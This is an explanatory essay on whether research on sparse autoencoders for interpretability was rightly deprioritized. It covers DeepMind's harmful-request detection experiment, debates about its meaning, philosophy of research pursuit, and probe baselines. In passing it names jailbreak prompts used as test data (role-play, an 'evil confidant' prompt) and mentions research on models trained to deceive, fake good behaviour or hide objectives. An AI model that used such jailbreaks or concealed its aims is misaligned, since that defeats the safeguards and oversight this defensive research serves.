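# Telling Warranted Deprioritization of an Alignment Method from Overcorrection

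## The decision and the four possible responses

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and to find out when they do not. Some researchers train models on human judgements of their answers, some have two models debate in front of a judge, and some work on interpretability, which means trying to understand what is happening inside a neural network. When one of these methods gives disappointing results, the people working on it have to decide how much to lower their confidence in it and how much to reduce their effort. Overcorrection means reducing either one more than the evidence and the costs justify.

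Researchers recently disagreed openly about whether to deprioritize sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a few active items from a large dictionary, in the hope that each item matches one concept. In March 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which had put much of its effort into SAEs, moved most of that effort to other work. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, writing for the team, reported that SAEs had done worse than a much simpler technique at detecting harmful requests, and that other groups had found similar failures. They guessed that the field had over-invested in SAEs. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, another interpretability researcher, knew of these results but still thought SAEs were promising. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, he wrote that people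 were now telling him that SAEs do not work and implying that he should find something else to do, which he thought was an overcorrection.

The two sides are closer than they sound. The DeepMind team said that SAEs are not useless and that some people should keep working on them. Garriga-Alonso claims only that they "kind of work now". They disagree about how much more work a partly working method deserves, and judging that requires knowing what the method does.

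### How SAEs, probes and steering work

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens. At every token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers called activations, with thousands of entries in a large model. We can treat this list as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Much interpretability work assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, so the further the arrow reaches in the "cat" direction, the more the model is representing cats.

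The obvious place to look for such directions is the single neuron, one entry in the list. That mostly failed, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The standard explanation is superposition: a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a combination of neurons, and the combinations overlap. (Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now disputes this explanation, but most of the work on SAEs took it for granted.)

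SAEs are an attempt to undo the overlap. An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes the activations *x* and computes a much longer list *f*, whose entries are the latents:

*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

Here *E* is a table of learned weights, *b* a list of learned offsets, and ReLU an operation that replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the latents alone:

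*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

Each column of *D* is a direction in activation space, the dictionary entry that belongs to one latent. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to make a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible over a very large number of activations:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*fᵢ*|

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total size of the active latents and is weighted by the constant λ. Some later designs replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the *k* largest latents and sets the rest to zero.

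A toy case shows what the penalty does. Suppose the activations have only two entries and the dictionary has three latents, with directions (1, 0) for cats, (0, 1) for France and (0.6, 0.8) for legal language. The model produces the activations (1.2, 1.6). Cats at 1.2 plus France at 1.6 would reconstruct them exactly, and so would legal language alone at 2.0. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.28 for the first combination and 0.20 for the second, so training favours the single latent. It also favours setting that latent slightly too low. At 1.95, the reconstruction error adds 0.0025 to the loss, but the penalty falls to 0.195, so the total is 0.1975. Because training minimises the sum of the two terms, some reconstruction error is normal when the penalty is used to produce sparsity.

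The loss does not measure whether latents are meaningful. A person, or more often another language model, labels each latent after training by reading the passages on which it is most active. An SAE can therefore score well on both terms of the loss and still contain latents that match no concept a human would recognize. The latents also cannot be checked against the language model's true concepts because, as Smith and colleagues point out, nobody has a list of them.

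A linear probe starts with a concept that somebody has already chosen. The researcher collects the model's activations on labelled examples, some with the property and some without, and fits one weight per entry so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. The newsletter Astral Codex Ten describes a simpler version, which averages the activations from many passages about cats and uses the result as the cat direction. In its three-neuron example, the average is (0.8, 0, 0.35). New activations of (0.9, 0.1, 0.3) would then score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.35, or about 0.83, while (0, 0.9, 0.2) would score 0.07, so a threshold between the two scores can serve as a detector. Probes take little compute, but they depend on the labelled examples. A probe fitted to pets may miss cats in a zoology paper, and it can't detect a concept that nobody thought to label.

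Steering changes a model's activations instead of reading them. The researcher picks a direction *d*, from an SAE latent, a probe or another source, and adds a multiple of it while the model is running, so that *x* becomes *x* + α*d*. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. In 2024 Anthropic briefly released Golden Gate Claude to the public, a version of its model that constantly brought up the Golden Gate Bridge because Anthropic had turned up the latent for it.

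### Why SAEs drew so much effort

Two groups, one of them at Anthropic, introduced SAEs for language models in 2023. Work on single neurons had stalled because of superposition, and SAEs looked like the missing step. Early results on very small networks were striking, and this kind of interpretability went on to receive tens of millions of dollars, according to Astral Codex Ten. SAEs also need no labels, so they might find concepts that nobody had thought to look for, which matters if a model may have aims its developers do not suspect. They also gave engineers something to scale. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reasoned that language models learn so many concepts that an autoencoder has to be very large to recover them all. Garriga-Alonso also attributes the interest in SAEs to the charisma of Neel Nanda, a co-author of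 the DeepMind announcement, and to the number of keen young researchers Nanda was mentoring.

Doubts grew alongside the effort. By the end of 2024, Nanda had given an invited talk, *Sparse Autoencoders*, on how well they worked and their biggest problems. Different teams got different dictionaries from the same model, and latents that had looked precise turned out to be vague on closer inspection. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), by Heap and colleagues, also raised the possibility that some of the apparent success had little to do with what a model had learned. The DeepMind announcement followed, and Garriga-Alonso regards it as the turning point.

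He gives two reasons for carrying on. The first is that SAEs already do some things decently. Many latents make no sense, but a good portion are interpretable, and on a standard set of tests individual latents predict many simple properties well, such as whether a word begins with the letter A. He concedes that SAEs capture only about 80% of the variation in a model's activations, but researchers can work around the gap. When they trace a circuit, the chain of internal steps behind a particular behaviour, they add an "error" node that holds everything the SAE failed to rebuild. They can then tell whether the SAE missed something relevant by checking how much that node matters for the behaviour. He thinks the result on random models mainly shows that automated labelling is still poor, and he expects labelling to improve as language models do.

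In the second part, on the future, Garriga-Alonso considers SAEs the best attempt so far to break a model's thinking into concepts, and he believes that finding those concepts is the only way to understand a model fully. He suggests several things to try, most of them untested. Concepts may not be directions, in which case a better account of their shape could improve SAEs quickly. An SAE might also choose its latents using earlier tokens or reinforcement learning. He says that SAEs never helped in his own research, which he attributes to working on networks small enough to analyse by hand.

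### Four responses and two errors

A team with a disappointing method can do one of four things.

It can continue, with the same claims and roughly the same effort. It can also narrow the claim, keeping the method but saying that it does less, or works in fewer settings, than people had said. Something like this happened in an exchange that the Anthropic researcher Marks copied to the Alignment Forum. A member of the DeepMind team recalled that people had initially hoped SAEs would find concepts nobody was looking for, represent them crisply, and ideally break a model down completely. Finding unsuspected concepts still looked promising, the team member wrote, but that alone is a weaker claim.

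The team can also deprioritize the method, which means moving most effort elsewhere while keeping the method available and staying open to a return. DeepMind's team chose this word, and it fits what they described. They would keep SAEs in the toolkit and could imagine coming back to them if someone made real progress on the core problems. The last response is to drop the method, and stop both developing and using it. Garriga-Alonso gives the example of the group around Lee Sharkey, which gave up on SAEs because of its theoretical views about what concepts in these models are, and began taking apart the model's weights instead of its activations.

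People easily swap one of these words for another, which can mislead readers. Garriga-Alonso wrote that the DeepMind team was "stopping work" on SAEs, which is stronger than what the team had said. Someone who knew the announcement only from that summary could reasonably take it as advice to drop SAEs. A team can also choose more than one response at once. In the same post, DeepMind's team narrowed its claim, saying SAEs would probably not transform the field, and deprioritized the method.

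One of the two ways to get the choice wrong is to keep a poor method. The team then spends money on salaries and computing time and, more importantly, gives up the work its people would otherwise have done. For DeepMind's team, that work included comparing versions of a model and studying models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive. In safety research, a poor method can also do harm if someone relies on it, since people who trust a monitor that misses what it should catch may be worse off than if they had no monitor.

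A team that gives up a good method loses whatever the method would have delivered, and this loss is much harder to see than the loss from staying with a poor one. Continued use of a poor method generates evidence that it is poor, but after everyone has left a good method, nobody runs the experiment that would show the mistake. Meanwhile, the code ages and the people who knew how to use it move on. Deprioritizing a method does less damage than dropping it, provided somebody keeps it in working order. The size of the loss depends on what else could do the same job. If Garriga-Alonso is right that nobody can fully understand these models without finding their concepts, and if no better tool than SAEs turns up for finding them, losing SAEs would be a serious setback. It would matter far less if Sharkey's group can reach that understanding through the weights.

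### Believing in a method and pursuing it

The claim "SAEs don't work" does not imply "you should work on something else." Philosophers of science commonly distinguish accepting a theory from pursuing it, as Larry Laudan did in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, while pursuing it means spending time developing and testing it, which a scientist can do without believing it. Nyrup explains in a thesis on the subject that Laudan was responding to some philosophers' conclusion that science is not rational, because scientists often take up theories with less support than the established rival. Laudan replied that a scientist can rationally accept the old theory while working on the new one.

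He also proposed a rule for each, based on a score: the number of problems a body of theory has solved, weighted by importance, minus the problems that count against it. Scientists should accept the body of theory with the highest score and pursue the one whose score is rising fastest. If one has a score of 50 and gains one point a year, while a newer one has a score of 10 and gains five a year, they should accept the first and pursue the second.

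Nearly everyone now accepts some version of the distinction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*, but many doubt that anyone can count and weigh problems as Laudan's rule requires. Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, criticized the rule for pursuit in particular, using cognitive science as the test case. Moser (1991), in *Scientific Rationality and Progress*, found the rule circular, because Laudan defined rational choice in terms of progress and progress in terms of adequately solved problems, but deciding which solutions are adequate requires a standard of rationality.

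This is a practical difficulty with SAEs. If a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity counts as a solved problem, SAEs were progressing well in 2024, when new designs kept appearing, and Laudan's rule favours pursuing them. The rule favours leaving them if a solved problem means a practical task on which an SAE beats a simpler technique, because DeepMind's team found few of those, mostly in niche settings. Someone has to decide which kind of progress matters before applying the rule. The DeepMind team did decide, and wanted far less work on the trade-off and more on the faults that hold SAEs back in practice.

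A more recent proposal also considers effort. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, treat pursuit as an investment under uncertainty, in which one weighs the knowledge a project may yield, and the chance that it will, against the effort it takes. One project is more worth pursuing than another if it offers a greater expected gain for the same effort, or the same expected gain for less effort. Usually projects differ in both, and someone has to use judgement. The idea goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who noticed, as Nyrup recounts, that an improbable hypothesis can deserve an early trial if the trial is quick and needs few resources. Peirce also expected the returns from any line of research to diminish until it no longer justified the resources it used.

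A team's belief in a method and its effort on that method can therefore change separately. A team may decide that SAEs are useful for fewer things than it thought and still assign several people to them, because it sees a specific fault that looks fixable. It may also stop researching a method it is convinced works, because there is little left to find out or because another method does the job with fewer resources. Linear probes are close to this second case. The usual way of fitting them, logistic regression, is decades old, and people can rely on it without a research programme to improve it.

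Garriga-Alonso has a good answer to anyone who concludes that nobody should work on SAEs because they work badly. He shows that there are things left to try and some reason to expect improvement. He says much less about how much effort those would take, or what the same researchers could achieve on other problems, and DeepMind's suspicion of over-investment depended on both questions. Some people could be right to keep working on SAEs even if too many were doing so in 2024.

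### Approach, method and implementation

It also matters whether a team is giving up an approach, a method or an implementation. "Interpretability failed" is a much broader claim than "SAEs failed", which is much broader than "this SAE failed". An approach is a general line of attack, such as finding concepts in a model's activations. A method is one way of carrying it out, such as training SAEs. An implementation is one concrete product of the method, such as Gemma Scope, the set of SAEs that DeepMind trained and released for its Gemma models.

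The DeepMind team deprioritized SAEs but still called interpreting the concepts in activations a crucial problem. Sharkey's group went further and moved from activations to weights. Anthropic researchers later showed that activations could be interpreted with quite different methods. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe activations in ordinary English and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. Like an SAE, the pair learns by reconstruction and without labels, but it uses sentences instead of a dictionary. A bad result from one trained SAE is evidence against SAEs in general only to the extent that other SAEs would have failed in the same way, and against reading concepts from activations only to the extent that methods like this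 one would have failed too.

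## What a negative result tests

For the first half of 2024, the DeepMind team mostly tried to improve scores for how well SAEs rebuilt a model's activations. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recalled that he did not think he had learned much from this, because nobody knew whether better scores meant a more useful technique. The team then asked what it could do with SAEs. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as noticing that a model is faking good behaviour, they should already make something new possible. The team therefore looked for a downstream task, one that can be stated without mentioning interpretability. The task had to have an objective score and matter to people outside the field, and the team wanted one where SAEs might have an edge. They chose detecting harmful requests.

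### The harmful-intent experiment

The detector reads a user's prompt and decides whether the user wants help with something harmful. The label depends only on what the user wants. A prompt containing a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to help when it would normally refuse, still counts as harmful even when the trick works.

The team hoped SAEs would outperform linear probes out of distribution (OOD), on test data that differ in kind from the training data. Nobody expected them to do so on familiar data, because linear probes, unlike SAEs, learn from labels.

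This hope came from considering the kinds of patterns a probe can learn. Some are noise, accidents of the particular training examples that enough data removes. Some are true signal and hold everywhere. The troublesome ones are spurious correlations, which hold throughout the data researchers collected but fail elsewhere. In the team's own data, the harmful prompts were all instructions while some harmless ones were questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. An ordinary, or dense, probe puts a weight on every entry in the activations, so it has many ways to pick up such correlations. A sparse probe uses only a few SAE latents. If harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and the SAE has a latent for each, a sparse probe should use those latents and have little room to learn anything else.

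The team used Gemma 2 9B IT, a chat model with about nine billion parameters, and read its activations at layer 20, where probing was most reliable. Taking the highest value across all the tokens in a prompt worked slightly better than reading only the marker that ends the user's turn. The team guessed that the model gathers information about the prompt's harmfulness at that marker.

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing models, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. To make the task harder in both directions, the team added jailbreaks to harmful requests and paired harmful-looking text with innocent requests, such as asking only how many words the text contained. This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples of the same kind.

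The 3,850 OOD examples came from different datasets than the training examples, including one full of harmless requests that sound toxic. The training set had four jailbreaks, including a role-play prompt and a string of characters found by automated search. The OOD set had two others, including a prompt for the model to play an "evil confidant". The innocent rewordings changed from counting words or ignoring an instruction to repeating the text in capitals or listing synonyms. Where the jailbreaks differed in strength, the team put the weaker ones in the training set so that the probes would be tested on stronger ones.

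The dense probe was close to perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on out-of-distribution data. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a flawless detector gets 1.

Smith and colleagues wrote in their post's opening summary that probes on a single latent were much worse and could not even fit the training data. But further down they reported that, after some extra training of the SAEs, the best single latent came close to the dense probe in some cases.

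A sparse probe with about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on new examples of the same kind. Five latents were enough for most of the improvement. But the sparse probes did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the out-of-distribution (OOD) set, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

DeepMind had trained its original SAEs for this model on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, so they might have missed concepts that matter mainly in conversations. The team finetuned them on real chats to make the comparison fair, but this closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Training new SAEs only on chats gave much the same result.

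Finally, the team trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. These probes don't have to be sparse and can use any information the reconstructions preserve. On familiar test data, such a probe scored only 0.0018 lower than a probe on the original activations. On the OOD set, it scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the finetuned SAEs. If these are differences in AUROC, the original probe misranked about one pair of prompts in a thousand on the OOD set, and the probe on reconstructions misranked about one in twenty.

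Two features of the design may have favoured the dense probe. The team found the question-mark problem by looking at which SAE latents best separated the two sets of prompts, and fixed it before running the comparison, so the dense probe benefited from cleaning that SAEs had made possible. Another group, however, had shown that simpler techniques can also find such faults. The choice of layer may also have mattered. In a comment on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about that other group's study, a reader pointed out that a model might represent a concept with a few latents at one layer and not at another. Testing at the wrong layer would hurt a sparse probe much more than a dense one, which can combine many weak signals. The respondent agreed in principle but doubted that it would make a big difference.

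### Which claims the experiment bears on

People had made at least five different claims for SAEs. The table lists them roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Claim | Does the harmful-intent experiment bear on it? |
|---|---|
| An SAE's dictionary is a complete and true list of the model's concepts | In part. The reconstructions had lost relevant information, so these SAEs were incomplete. Whether their latents are the model's own concepts is a separate matter |
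| Each latent matches one crisp concept | Only if harmful intent is one of the model's concepts, or a simple combination of a few |
| SAEs beat simpler techniques on concepts that people already know | Yes, directly, for one concept |
| SAEs discover concepts that nobody was looking for | No |
| SAEs help people debug their data | Only by accident. The team found the question-mark problem this way |

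A stronger claim on this list does not always imply a weaker one. For example, a complete list of crisp concepts might not improve anyone's detector. The DeepMind team had no list of a model's true concepts to compare against, so they tested the two strongest claims through a prediction. If SAEs find crisp concepts, a sparse probe should generalize well. The prediction failed, so either the SAEs did not find crisp concepts or finding them does not imply that a sparse probe should generalize well.

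Smith and colleagues considered three possible explanations for the negative result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have given a poor sparse probe. It may be simple, but the SAEs may have captured the relevant concepts messily or missed some of them. Or the SAEs may have represented the spurious patterns as well as the real ones, in which case making the probe sparse would not have favored the real ones.

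The team guessed that several of these explanations were true at once, and they need different responses. Better training could fix messy or missing latents. Researchers could delete latents that look spurious, but the team had in effect already done this when it cleaned the data. If harmful intent is not a simple concept, the problem may be deep, because it is the sort of concept people want SAEs to isolate. Or the concept may just be vague and depend on the values of whoever labels the prompts, though then it is odd that a linear probe generalized so well. By the end, the team was much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe out of distribution.

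### Whether a perfect SAE would have passed

Marks thought that sparse probes might not generalize much better than dense ones even if SAEs broke activations down perfectly into concepts that people understand, with nothing missing. In his view, the experiment tested the broader idea that classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He argued that the failure of this idea shows a limit of interpretability in general, rather than of SAEs in particular, in a setting where nobody had a strong reason to expect interpretability to help.

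He would be right in a case like this one. Suppose a perfect SAE has one latent for weapons, one for poisons, one for fraud and two hundred more for other kinds of harm. A probe limited to 20 latents will use those for the kinds of harm that are common in its training data. If the new data contain a lot of stalking and blackmail, it will miss them. A dense probe might have learned a direction that all kinds of harm share, and it would then outperform the sparse probe even though the SAE is perfect.

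Another reader in the same discussion worried that the model's concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from what the people labelling the prompts had in mind (the reader called the model's version "schmarmful intent"). An SAE that found the model's version would do a little worse at predicting human labels, even though that version is what someone trying to understand the model should want. The reader suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it is about to refuse, which would better test whether SAEs find the concepts a model uses.

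Nanda replied to Marks that this experiment was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. Several other practical attempts had failed, SAEs had turned out to have many faults, and the few successes seemed contrived or were all in discovery. He added that his colleagues disagreed about how much weight the OOD result deserved. He also said that the size of the gap mattered. He would have been happy with SAEs that did slightly worse than probes, but a large gap meant that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a real concept for the model or because the SAEs were bad. People care about detecting harmful intent, so if probes can do it and SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs whatever the reason.

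Marks and Nanda were mostly arguing about different rows of the table. Marks is right that a poor sparse probe does not show that latents are blurry or that the dictionary is incomplete. But Nanda's point about performance on known concepts also holds, because someone who needs a detector can choose the better one without knowing why the other did worse.

The probes on reconstructions are an exception to Marks's objection because they test the SAEs and not just the idea of sparse classifiers. A perfect SAE would rebuild the activations exactly, so a probe on the reconstructions would do as well as a probe on the originals. In the experiment it did worse out of distribution, so these SAEs had lost information that mattered for the task. Marks accepted poor reconstruction as a reason to think less of SAEs in particular, at least for people who had expected better. The evidence is limited to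 DeepMind's SAEs for one layer of one model.

Marks also wanted some researchers to draw a broader lesson than they had. He counts a linear probe as ordinary machine learning if it is used only as a classifier and nobody examines the direction it finds. In his view, a task on which such a probe beats an SAE therefore does not need interpretability at all. One participant who had worked on the early experiments answered that he had become more doubtful about interpretability in general. On this view, the DeepMind result is weaker evidence against SAEs than people thought, and stronger evidence against interpretability as an approach.

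### Known and unknown concepts

Nanda had mentioned that SAEs had succeeded mostly in discovery. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) turned this into a general account of what SAEs are for in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. They argued that SAEs had failed at tasks where the researcher starts with a concept and then tries to detect it, steer towards it or make a model forget it, and had succeeded at tasks where the researcher is looking for a concept they don't yet know. In their view, SAEs may be weak at acting on known concepts but are powerful at discovering unknown ones.

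A familiar concept can be "unknown" in their sense if the researcher could not have named it as the answer beforehand. For example, everyone knows what surprise is, but a researcher may not know that surprise is what makes people click on a headline.

The main example of success in *Position* is a method for generating hypotheses about text. Researchers train an SAE on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole texts, and pick out the latents that predict some outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. A language model then describes each chosen latent in words, as a hypothesis to test. Movva, who co-wrote *Position*, led that work. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, prompting a language model, or using the embeddings without an SAE, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

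In the other example, Anthropic researchers studied a model as it completed a rhyming couplet. When the first line ended in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme in advance. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model, and few people would have known to train a probe for this kind of planning.

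Anyone who narrows a claim after bad results may just be fitting it to the good ones. Peng and colleagues give several reasons for their division, some stronger than others.

The best argument is that unreliable latents do less damage in discovery, because someone can check what they suggest. Suppose a latent for surprise responds to only half of the surprising headlines. It is a poor detector, but it may be good enough as a source of hypotheses. Once it has suggested surprise, the researcher can label all the headlines for surprise, check whether the surprising ones get more clicks, and ignore the SAE from then on. The argument would have been just as good before anyone ran the negative experiments.

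However, checking can only remove wrong suggestions, not supply missing ones. If the dictionary has no latent for the concept that matters, the researcher will never see that concept suggested. A social scientist can accept that limitation, but someone searching a model for hidden aims may not be able to.

Their explanation for the failures in detection is weaker. They argue that classifiers do worse on an SAE's reconstruction because it contains less information than the original activations. But less information does not necessarily make a classifier worse. The DeepMind team had expected sparse probes to generalize better because they would ignore most of what is in the activations. Whether losing information helps or hurts depends on how much of it was spurious, and nobody could have known that from the argument alone.

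Peng and colleagues also acknowledge a growing number of good results on known concepts, including in steering, and say they do not mean to rule out more such exceptions. That is honest, but it makes the negative half of their claim hard to refute. The positive half is easier to refute, because simpler techniques might turn out to be just as good at discovery.

Marks had already given examples of this. In an auditing game, where players try to work out what objective researchers have hidden in a model, searching text by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs. Linear probes could also find spurious correlations in data, a use for which the DeepMind team had praised SAEs. Another participant in that discussion compared SAEs to clustering and other techniques that learn without labels, which are good for a first look but inconsistent after that. Once a researcher has a hypothesis, a technique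 that uses labels will probably do better. The participant was unsure whether SAEs are better even for the first look, since some alternatives need no access to a model's internals and have no large upfront cost.

Later evidence has mostly favoured the division. In his December 2025 talk, Nanda called SAEs "actually pretty great" for coming up with unexpected hypotheses, but said simple techniques beat them on known concepts. His team had reached this view by trying out tasks, but he was also summarising many of the results that Peng and colleagues had used. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) provided a more independent test. It trained SAEs on an image model's activations without telling them which objects people had labelled in the pictures, then checked whether single latents matched labelled objects such as "person" or "toilet". Even a basic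 SAE recovered these objects better than older techniques that also learn without labels, although one of these, a form of matrix factorization, was a strong competitor.

This test used almost the same measurement as DeepMind's probes on single latents. Both measured how well one latent predicted a concept that people had already named. The SAEs did poorly against a probe trained on labels but well against techniques that didn't use them, so the results differ because of the labels. Knowing the concept matters mainly because people can usually label what they know.

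Marks puts only about 35% of interpretability's expected value in finding problems that nobody anticipated. He sees most of the value in overseeing a model's thinking when no data isolate the part that matters. For example, a model may tell people what it believes to be true or what they believe to be true. The difference is easy to describe, but both habits produce the same answers wherever people already know the truth, so it is hard to collect examples that separate them.

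Marks and his co-authors had tried a small version of this on a classifier that was supposed to infer people's professions from short biographies but had come to rely on gender. They inspected SAE latents and switched off the ones that seemed to be about gender, which removed much of the problem without any examples labelled for gender. Marks regards this kind of experiment, in which people use their understanding to choose the latents, as a fair test of interpretability. Simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, which made him less confident that the technique would succeed on harder cases. Another participant doubted that such cases would come up often if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

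The narrower claim is therefore easier to defend as a claim about labels: SAEs are worth trying when nobody has labels for the concept that matters, either because nobody has thought of the concept or because nobody can collect the labels. This version explains why a linear probe won at detecting harmful intent, and it doesn't rely on the doubtful argument about lost information. It also covers the cases that interest Marks. It would be wrong if simple techniques that need no labels regularly did as well as SAEs.

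### From "deprioritising" to "SAEs don't work"

The DeepMind post *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research* made a narrower claim than its title suggests. The team deprioritized "fundamental SAE research", meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs, as opposed to using them. Smith and colleagues called their results disheartening but not enough by themselves to justify a change of direction. They wrote that no single failure should change anyone's view very much, because nobody yet knew which tasks suit SAEs, and they declined to extrapolate to every out-of-distribution setting. They were persuaded by the overall pattern, reasoning that if SAEs were a big step forward, good uses should not have been so hard to find.

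They doubted more firmly that SAEs would transform the field, and thought it plausible that SAEs never would. Even so, they found it extremely hard to tell fixable faults from unfixable ones.

"SAEs don't work", the version that Garriga-Alonso kept hearing, leaves out the task and the comparison. A 20-latent probe that detects harmful requests well on familiar data and less well on new jailbreaks does work, but not as well as a probe that needs far fewer resources. In his own summary, Garriga-Alonso wrote that the team was turning to probes, the baseline that had performed better, but the post also listed other plans, such as studying models that reason at length before they answer.

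Others overstated the announcement's scope. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that efforts to reverse-engineer the inner workings of AI models have produced almost nothing of use. They open the newsletter version by stating that Google DeepMind was deprioritizing its work on mechanistic interpretability, the whole field to which SAEs belong. In the version published by the magazine AI Frontiers, which carries the same date, they accurately state that DeepMind researchers were deprioritizing only their work on SAEs, "their leading approach to mechanistic interpretability". Further down, both versions describe the SAE results correctly, and the argument also draws on the disappointing history of several other methods. But someone who read only the newsletter's first sentence would think that DeepMind was retreating from the whole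 field.

*Why SAE in LLM is false*, a LessWrong post, went further and cited the announcement to argue that SAEs are "fundamentally wrong" in their mathematical assumptions. The DeepMind team had considered explanations of that kind for its results, along with others that better training might fix, but could not tell which were correct.

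## Comparing a method with strong baselines

The DeepMind team's SAE result was disappointing only in comparison with a linear probe the team had also trained. A detector made of 20 latents did well on familiar prompts and would have looked like a success on its own. The probe served as the baseline, the simpler or standard technique against which researchers compare a method.

If nobody has tuned the simpler technique properly, or nobody has thought of the best one, the baseline is weak. A poor method then wins a comparison it should have lost, and people go on working on it. A baseline can also be unfairly strong, which makes a good method look poor. It may have used labelled examples that the method did without, been tuned more, or been given an easier version of the task. Both problems have occurred with SAEs.

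### SAE probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes much more widely than the DeepMind team had, though the two projects were not fully independent, since Nanda was the senior author. They expected SAE probes to lose to the baselines when data were plentiful, because an SAE discards some information. But they thought starting from a short list of sensible concepts might help when data were scarce or unreliable, so they looked for an advantage there.

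They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they ran Gemma 2 9B on the texts and recorded its activations at the last token. To build an SAE probe, they compared each latent's average activity on the positive and negative examples, kept the 16 or 128 latents that differed most, and fitted a logistic regression to those. They trained five kinds of baseline on the original activations: logistic regression, regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

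Comparing SAE probes with baselines by the best test score in each group favours whichever group has more entries. Suppose 20 SAE probes all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and chance moves each test score independently by about 0.02. The best of the 20 will typically score about 0.84, and will seem to beat a baseline whose true AUROC is 0.82.

Kantamneni and colleagues instead asked whether SAE probes would help someone who already had the other methods. They called this the "quiver of arrows" test. An imagined practitioner trains all five baselines, picks the one that does best on validation data, and records its score on the test data, then repeats the process with SAE probes added to the options. The difference between the two test scores is what the SAEs added. It can be negative, because an SAE probe may be picked for a lucky validation score and then do worse on the test data than the best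 baseline.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes did not help under the harder conditions either.

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver of arrows | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | Quiver of arrows | No average gain |
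| Label noise | Flipped up to half of the training labels | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No average gain |
| Distribution shift | Altered the test texts for 8 tasks, for example by translating them | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

The quiver test makes no sense in the last two conditions, because the validation data no longer resemble the test data and the practitioner would have no basis for choosing a method. In the other two conditions, SAEs had a real chance, since the practitioner picked them for as many as 40 tasks.

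In one failure under distribution shift, the task was to detect the phrase "living room", with training sentences in English and test sentences in French. The best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. It responded strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one, so it had detected the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room. The researchers suspected that some latents were spurious, so they had a language model rank them by relevance and removed the least relevant. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, far less than the drop caused by the shift.

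### Gains that disappeared

The same researchers had published more favourable results a few months earlier. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that they had really wanted SAEs to win, but promising results kept disappearing when they looked hard for a strong baseline.

For instance, SAE probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but the researchers had been picking winners by test score. When they picked by validation score instead, they could no longer tell in advance which method would do better.

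Another gain came from a dataset of human and AI-written texts. One SAE latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so the latent had revealed a flaw in the data. The researchers thought they could have found this only with an SAE. Nanda then suggested running the ordinary probe over a large collection of unrelated text to see which tokens it scored highest, and these were also punctuation.

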